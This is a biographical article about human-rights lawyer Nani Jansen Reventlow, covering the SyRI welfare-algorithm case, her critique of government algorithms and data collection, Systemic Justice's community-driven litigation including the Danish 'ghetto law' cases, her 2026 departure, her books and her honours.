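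The coalition believes that the case changed Dutch public opinion about such systems. There were other signs of an effect. Soon after the ruling, the Dutch employment agency and the tax service announced that they would review their own fraud detection. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, by the founder of a New York University project on the subject, predicted that the ruling would resonate far beyond the country. Foreign courts do not have to follow a Dutch district court, though they can borrow its reasoning. The judgment ended SyRI, but profiling continued in the Netherlands. In December 2020 the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a bill that let public bodies and private companies share data for profiling. Jansen Reventlow warned that its powers went further than SyRI's. The bill later became law and took effect in March 2025.

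### Her argument about algorithms and data

Jansen Reventlow gave that warning in July 2021 in openDemocracy's *Government algorithms are out of control and ruin lives*. Her main example was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities singled out parents for fraud checks because of their ethnic origin or dual nationality, and made families repay tens of thousands of euros. An estimate at the time put the number of wrongly accused parents at 46,000. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

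She also wrote that governments automate benefits decisions in societies that already treat poverty as suspicious and whose institutions discriminate by race. She argued that software used in that setting makes existing discrimination faster and harder to escape, and that making the software more accurate does not solve the problem, because "even a perfectly working tool of oppression is still a tool of oppression". In an article for the World Economic Forum (2021) that month, she called it a misconception that better datasets would make the technology acceptable, and said people should first ask whether a government ought to use such a system at all.

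This argument is strong against a system like SyRI, which the authorities used to look for suspects in poor neighbourhoods, but weaker against one meant to help people. An accurate program could find families who have not claimed a benefit they are entitled to, and fewer errors would mean more money for them. Jansen Reventlow partly allowed for this by insisting that context matters as much as the technology.

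She also criticised the European Union's draft law on AI, published in April 2021, because it gave people harmed by an AI system no direct way to seek redress. The final AI Act of 2024 partly meets that objection by adding a right to complain to a regulator and a right to an explanation of certain decisions. But it regulates most systems that assess benefit claims as high-risk products, whereas she would first have asked whether to use them. Secrecy also persisted after the benefits scandal. For Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, journalists still had to file a freedom of information request to find out whether the city of Utrecht used algorithms on welfare recipients.

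A year earlier, after the murder of George Floyd, she had criticised another popular remedy in "Data collection is not the solution for Europe's racism problem", which Al Jazeera published in July 2020. Most European countries collect little data on race or ethnicity, and many campaigners want them to collect more. She argued that the United States had plenty of data on police killings of Black people but lacked the political will to act on it. Officials can also later use data they collected with good intentions to scapegoat a minority.

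The European Roma Rights Centre, which litigates against discrimination, took up her argument two years later. In *Justice Denied*, Rorke (2022) accepted the danger, citing a former Slovak interior minister who had called for statistics on "Roma crimes" so that the state could target Roma. Rorke still concluded that campaigners need ethnic data, because governments deny that their police and courts discriminate, and judges want evidence. This matters to a strategic litigator, because a rule that looks neutral may hit one group much harder than others, which is difficult to prove without figures. The critics of SyRI also relied on data when they showed where the authorities had used the system. Jansen Reventlow's article is more convincing as a warning about who holds the data than as a reason to collect less.

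European policy has moved towards collecting more equality data. The European Commission later issued guidelines on gathering it, in which it called such data essential for checking whether states meet their human-rights obligations, The Brussels Times reported. The guidelines also require legal safeguards, which address part of her concern.

Jansen Reventlow's CV also says that she helped the office of the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights with two papers on AI, *Unboxing Artificial Intelligence: 10 steps to protect Human Rights* (2019) and *Human rights by design* (2023). Their recommendations do not bind governments, and her contribution cannot be separated from that of the Commissioner's staff. The 2019 paper begins with human-rights impact assessments, but in 2021 she quoted with approval a statement by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, that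 no risk assessment could undo centuries of discrimination. The two positions are compatible if an assessment can lead to a decision not to use the system. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty on AI and human rights, which will bind the states that ratify it.

### Decolonising the digital rights field

Jansen Reventlow noticed in the group photo from DFF's 2018 strategy meeting that she was the only person of colour. At a conference on AI and human rights in Helsinki, she counted two women of colour, including herself, among more than 300 people, and asked from the stage why a meeting about discrimination looked like that.

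In September 2019 she published an essay arguing that "diversity and inclusion" was not enough for the digital rights field. She developed the point in a talk, *Decolonising Digital Rights*, calling the phrase a euphemism and saying that DFF wanted to change the field's power structures. An organisation can hire more people of colour while the same people go on choosing what it works on and how it spends its money. She and her colleagues used "decolonising" to mean changing who makes those decisions.

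DFF and EDRi began by talking to more than 30 individuals and organisations, many of them outside the field. In 2021 five working groups started to design a multi-year programme covering funding, collaboration and other subjects. DFF also launched Digital Rights for All, which helped groups working on racial, social and economic justice to challenge harmful technology. Its staff surveyed 200 such groups, then ran workshops on subjects including digital policing and migration. Participants asked for more material about Europe.

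DFF's grants changed more slowly than its language. By the end of 2020, only four of its 44 grants had gone to groups focused on a particular disadvantaged community. The change came mostly after Jansen Reventlow left. In 2024, 11 of 25 grants went to groups representing marginalised communities and only four to digital rights organisations. A specialist group could fairly object that DFF was founded to fill a gap in its funding, and that it now competes with many more applicants for limited money. DFF argues that people who suffer a harm should have a central role in the cases about it. The later grants suggest that they can also win, as when the Dutch human-rights institute found in 2024 that the bank ING's terrorism checks had discriminated against customers whose names did not sound Dutch. PILP had helped three of those customers to complain.

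The process also changed DFF as an employer. Darrah Hassell writes that staff called for big changes in how the organisation worked. In 2024 DFF replaced its single director with two co-directors, Hassell and Nikita Kekana, and it has since moved to a four-day week. Also in 2024, Laurence Meyer, who had led the decolonising programme, co-founded Weaving Liberation, a separate organisation that DFF still hosts.

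By September 2026 DFF had made 165 grants worth nearly €6 million to more than 100 groups in 30 countries. One of its new grants in the winter of 2025–2026 funded preparatory work by the Black Sex Worker Collective in Berlin against platforms that remove sex workers' accounts. DFF also runs a hub for legal strategies on AI and the infrastructure behind it. According to fundsforNGOs, which reposted the call for applications for early 2026, other digital rights practitioners now decide which applicants get grants.

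## Systemic Justice, her departure in 2026 and her present work

At DFF, Jansen Reventlow came to doubt how other people designed the cases she funded. In the introduction to her book *Radicale rechtvaardigheid* (2024), she writes that traditional lawyering does not serve marginalised communities, because lawyers walk in and take charge. Jonathan McCully, who became Systemic Justice's first Head of Legal, had seen the same problem. In her farewell remarks, Jansen Reventlow called it "a no-brainer" to follow the communities' lead instead.

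Systemic Justice's *Strategic plan, 2022-2026* (2023) gives two examples of movements that won important cases but drew complaints about who chose their goals. Climate cases have pushed governments to cut emissions but have not addressed the needs of marginalised groups. A national emissions target does little, for instance, for families beside a busy road who want cleaner air now. Critics of the marriage-equality movement say it favoured white people and conventional relationships. High fees, complex procedures and a legal profession that does not reflect society also keep many groups out of court.

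Jansen Reventlow founded Systemic Justice in 2021 as a non-profit under Dutch law. It calls itself the first Black-founded organisation in Europe to take this approach, with a staff of mostly Black people and people of colour. She planned 2022 to 2026 as a pilot phase.

The staff began by finding out who was already resisting injustice in Europe and what those groups wanted. They identified just over 1,000 organisations in 2022. By 2023 they focused their research on two themes, climate justice and social protection, which is public support for people who are poor, ill or disabled. They later extended the list to 3,000. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Nani Jansen Reventlow, the Founder of Systemic Justice*, she said that technology had come up less often in the 2022 research than she expected. Forty further interviews showed that technology was making existing problems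 worse, for instance when databases built on racial profiling shaped how the police or social services treated people.

### How community-driven litigation works

In community-driven litigation, the people affected by an injustice decide whether, why and how to go to court, and lawyers follow their lead. Jansen Reventlow distinguishes this from consulting a community, or even putting it at the centre of a case, because lawyers can still write the strategy in both approaches.

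Systemic Justice's lawyers first try to win a group's trust. They then discuss what larger change the group wants, whether it wants to use litigation and is prepared for it, and which shorter-term steps could become legal actions. The group may well decide against going to court. Systemic Justice also holds regular drop-in calls, where staff help people find support for problems outside its field.

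The next step is legal education. An introductory workshop begins with the group's vision, then covers what strategic litigation is and how earlier campaigns used the courts. The staff spread one workshop over several months for the Alliance for Inclusive Education, a British disability organisation, and provided sign-language interpretation and easy-to-read materials. In 2025 they also published Arabic, Dutch and Somali versions of their guide to legal action for communities.

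A group that wants to continue begins what Systemic Justice calls a litigation readiness journey. In the first stage, the group works out the issues, possible targets of legal action and potential allies over five or six workshops and strategy sessions. The resulting strategy covers the goals, the order of the legal steps, the money and people needed, and the risks. The lawyers do the research but are not supposed to push their own ideas about what to litigate. They also plan the support that members will need to stay involved for years.

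The group and the lawyers choose cases only after that. According to Systemic Justice's *The long road to litigation*, they must then gather evidence, find allies and money, and plan publicity before drafting and filing the claim. Any hearings, the decision and possible appeals follow, and then the work of making sure a favourable judgment changes something. Under the *Strategic plan, 2022-2026* as updated in 2025, communities also make the tactical decisions and help shape the legal arguments.

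This division of work is harder to maintain once a case is in court. Systemic Justice wants the community, rather than an individual lawyer or claimant, to own any success. But courts usually hear named claimants, and lawyers owe duties to their clients. If the government offers one claimant a good settlement, that person may want to accept while the rest of the community wants a judgment. A group can discuss this during long preparation before filing, but the discussion does not bind a claimant who later changes their mind.

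### The Danish housing cases

The partnership with the most visible results so far is in Denmark, where Systemic Justice and Almen Modstand, a grassroots housing movement, have for several years supported residents affected by the 2018 "ghetto law", part of what campaigners call the "Ghetto Package". The law applies its harshest measures to certain social housing areas where more than half the residents are immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants. Landlords there must sharply reduce their stock of family social housing, for example by selling or demolishing homes. Thousands of people have lost their homes, according to Systemic Justice's *Annual Report 2025*.

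In 2020 residents of Mjølnerparken, a neighbourhood in Copenhagen, challenged a Danish law in court with the help of the Open Society Justice Initiative. Susheela Math led the Initiative's work on the case before succeeding McCully as Systemic Justice's Head of Legal in July 2025. In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, found that central parts of the law may amount to racial discrimination. Systemic Justice had helped the residents and their Danish lawyers prepare for the ruling, and on the day it held a press conference in the neighbourhood's community centre so that residents could explain the case to the world's media themselves.

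Math called for Denmark to repeal the law without waiting to lose in its own courts. But on 23 November 2026, in a separate case, the Danish Supreme Court ruled against tenants from Nøjsomhed, a housing area in Helsingør. *Denmark's top court backs 'ghetto law' evictions* (Little and Rasmussen, 2026) reported that a housing association had ended 91 leases there to keep the area from being classed as a "hard ghetto". That label would have forced it to cut its family social housing by 60%.

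The judges found no direct discrimination, which means treating a person worse because of race or ethnic origin. According to B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026), they also saw nothing in the case that would establish indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. Larsen (2026), in *Almen Modstand*, quotes Peter Iversen, a spokesperson for the movement, as saying that the Supreme Court had failed in its task as the highest guarantor of legal protection in Denmark.

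Neither case tests whether community-driven litigation wins in court. The Open Society Justice Initiative backed the Mjølnerparken residents, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights backed the tenants in Helsingør. Systemic Justice contributed by preparing residents, bringing them publicity and planning further challenges. This work may matter more after a defeat, since Almen Modstand has to continue its campaign without the judgment it wanted.

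### What Systemic Justice had achieved by 2026

Most of Systemic Justice's own work was still at an earlier stage. In 2025 it ran 14 workshops, online and in countries including Denmark, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Two of them, on climate justice, brought together 11 organisations. It also began three litigation readiness journeys, on intersex rights, on disability and gender justice, and on inclusive education.

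The education partner, Global Child and Maternal Health, campaigns for children in England with special educational needs and disabilities. It had earlier found racial disparities in provision, with Black children at a particular disadvantage. In the work with Systemic Justice, affected families and other community members identified the structural changes that would give children timely and fair support. The lawyers were also working with a feminist collective that wants to challenge the sale of certain beauty products to Black women and children, after studies linked the products to cancer, kidney failure and other harms.

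Systemic Justice's 2025 report describes no judgment in a case the organisation had brought itself, and its plans for 2026 were to "build cases and file litigation as appropriate". The 2025 version of the strategic plan called for partnerships with at least six communities that would prepare for litigation and then take cases. Systemic Justice was therefore behind its own plan on litigation, the work that would best test its model.

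The plan also promised an external evaluation of the pilot in 2026. Benjamin, the new executive director, instead described a review the organisation had conducted itself, with input from partners and others who work with it. The review found that its account of how it brings about change was still relevant. People who chose to work with Systemic Justice can judge well whether it treated them with respect, but they cannot show that its method produces better cases than ordinary lawyering. Systemic Justice reported that staff at a retreat in spring 2026 discussed how to explain more clearly the path from a first meeting to long-term collaboration and action.

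### Time, money and the master's tools

In *The long road to litigation*, Systemic Justice responds to criticism about slowness by pointing out that most of the work on a strategic case happens outside the courtroom. It cites Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a US Supreme Court justice, who took six women's equality cases over ten years as part of one strategy. Communities also need time to learn what the law can do, particularly if it has harmed them before.

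The example supports planning a series of cases before filing the first one. It is weaker support for a long period without any cases, because Ginsburg took cases throughout that decade and, as the lawyer, made the strategic decisions herself. During a delay, deadlines for claims can pass and people can lose their homes. The tenants in Helsingør received their notices in January 2020 and waited almost seven years for a final answer, and any time spent on preparation adds to a wait like that.

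The preparation also costs money. Systemic Justice had an income of €1,371,146 in 2025, about 99% of it from philanthropic grants. DFF, by contrast, gave the coalition against SyRI about €61,000 for one level of court. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Systemic Justice, because that coalition already had experienced litigators, while Systemic Justice spends much of its money helping groups that have never considered a lawsuit. Still, donors will eventually want to know whether the cases justify the years of preparation.

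Jansen Reventlow tried to limit the donors' influence. Under the strategic plan, no funder may dictate which issues or partners the organisation takes on, and no source should provide more than 30% of its annual income. In 2025 no donor gave more than €250,000, well within that limit. Systemic Justice does not ask the communities it serves for donations. It accepts that philanthropy needs to change, but considers the work too urgent to wait for that.

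A deeper objection comes from the American writer Audre Lorde, who warned that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house". Courts apply laws made by the states that communities are fighting, and they can give an unjust policy more legitimacy by upholding it. Jansen Reventlow drew on Lorde's phrase for the title of an essay on litigation for systemic change. Her practical answer is to treat the courts as one tool alongside campaigning and political pressure, and to let the people affected decide whether to use it.

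She is stricter about technology than about the courts. In the same interview with the European AI & Society Fund, she said that technology built "for good" will never truly attain justice, because the industry grew out of an oppressive system. The same reasoning could have led her to give up on the courts. One difference is that judges have to give reasons and can rule against the state that appointed them, as the African Court and the Dutch court in the SyRI case did. Judges often do not rule against the state, however, as in the Helsingør judgment.

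### The handover to Saranel Benjamin

On 2 July 2025 Jansen Reventlow announced that she would leave Systemic Justice a year later. She had also left DFF after about five years, but this time she had not set a departure date at the start. She had only imagined an "ejector seat button" at ten years, to protect the organisation from founder's syndrome, in which a founder stays in charge longer than is good for the work.

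Her main reason for leaving was that the organisation needed a different kind of leader. Jansen Reventlow wrote that she loved designing new projects but was a "deeply reluctant" manager who found the daily running of an organisation draining. She had long felt guilty about wanting to do only "the fun bit", until she learned that other people enjoy the phase she avoids.

She did not blame founders alone for staying too long. Funders become uneasy when a leader leaves, and some write conditions about it into their grants. Many fellowships help people start something, but almost none help them leave. She also criticised the habit of keeping founders on as advisers or board members, which lets them hold on to power.

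Systemic Justice appointed Saranel Benjamin in September 2025. Benjamin had 30 years' experience as an advocate for racial, social and economic justice and had worked at Oxfam GB and at Mama Cash, a feminist fund. She spent nine months learning how the organisation worked while Jansen Reventlow was still there. The two also travelled to meet funders, partners and other contacts because they did not want to make introductions by email alone.

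Some people thought a nine-month handover was too long and would frustrate Benjamin, and suspected founder's syndrome. Benjamin answered that Jansen Reventlow had designed the handover so that both the new director and the organisation would succeed, and that the time had allowed her to learn thoroughly what she was taking over. McCully had also just left to write plays, so the organisation would have lost much of its remaining early experience if Jansen Reventlow had left quickly.

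Benjamin gave this answer in a speech at the organisation's fifth-anniversary celebration, the day before her predecessor left, where criticism would have been out of place. The stronger evidence against founder's syndrome is that Jansen Reventlow left on 30 June 2026, as planned. The next strategic plan will show how freely Benjamin can change course. Systemic Justice first intended to publish it in June 2026, but Benjamin later announced it for early October. She called it the "next" plan rather than the "new" one because she wanted to build on what she had inherited.

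### Two books

*Radicale rechtvaardigheid* is a collection of nine essays on activism, litigation, climate justice, free speech, digital rights and reparations. Pluto Press published the English edition, *Radical Justice*, on 20 March 2026. The book's central argument is that people do not have to wait for a leader or an institution to fix an unjust society, because everyone has some sphere of influence in which to act. Each chapter offers ways to learn, reflect and act.

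The book also examines how ordinary language hides power. Jansen Reventlow asks whether people are really "vulnerable" or whether others subject them to several forms of oppression. Similarly, "minority" suggests a fixed characteristic, while "marginalised" points to something society does. The distinction matters in her legal work because a lawyer who sees clients as oppressed rather than vulnerable may ask what they want to change instead of setting out to protect them.

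She also writes about her own working life. She found that racism was better hidden in human-rights organisations than at her law firm but no less dangerous, and that founding an organisation did not protect her from it. Other women of colour had told her of similar experiences, such as boards that undermined the director they should have supported. One of the essays criticises hero worship in activism. She returned to the subject in her announcement, writing that hero worship can threaten the continuity of the work and stop new initiatives from forming.

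With Eddie Bruce-Jones, Lyn K. L. Tjoin Soei Len and Adam Weiss, she also edited *Intersectionality and Human Rights*, which reimagines judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. An intersectional approach looks at how several grounds of disadvantage act together. For example, a court that examines race and gender separately may miss an employer's discrimination against Black women if Black men and white women have no complaint. Reimagined judgments have no legal force, but lawyers can try their reasoning in real cases.

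### Present roles and honours

Jansen Reventlow now works as an author and takes on selected consultancy projects. In late November 2026, her website listed no new employer and announced a Danish edition of *Radical Justice* for that month. The Prince Claus Fund, an Amsterdam organisation that supports artists and cultural work, listed her on its supervisory board in September 2026.

Just before she left Systemic Justice, her website also listed her as a member of Doughty Street's Academic Expert Panel and, since 2024, of the human rights committee of the Advisory Council on International Affairs, which advises the Dutch government and parliament. It is less clear whether she still teaches at Oxford. One page of her website still listed the post in June 2026, but her list of affiliations from that month omitted it, as did her homepage in November.

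The table below draws mainly on the list of honours on Jansen Reventlow's website. Four of the nine honours recognise her work on digital rights. The 2015 prize went to MLDI, where she was legal director, not to her personally. She dates her fellowship at Ashoka, a network of social entrepreneurs, to 2021, but other sources give 2023.

| Year | Honour | Given by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Prize for Excellence in Legal Services (to MLDI) | Columbia University Global Freedom of Expression | Work on the *Konaté* case |
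| 2018 | Internet & Society Award | Oxford Internet Institute | Founding DFF |
| 2019 | Soho House Pioneer | Soho House, a private members' club | Human-rights work |
| 2020 | Place in the "Women Inspiring Change" portrait exhibition | Harvard Law School | Inspiring change, for International Women's Day |
| 2021 | Felipe Rodriguez Award | Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group | Contribution to the right to privacy |
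| 2021 | Stefan A. Riesenfeld Memorial Award | *Berkeley Journal of International Law* | Contribution to international law |
| 2021 | Place on a list of visionary tech leaders in Europe | Politico | Work to decolonise digital rights and connect the field with social justice groups |
| 2021 or 2023 | Ashoka Fellowship | Ashoka | Work as a social entrepreneur |
| 2024 | Lifetime Achievement Award | Internet Society Netherlands | Work to advance digital rights |
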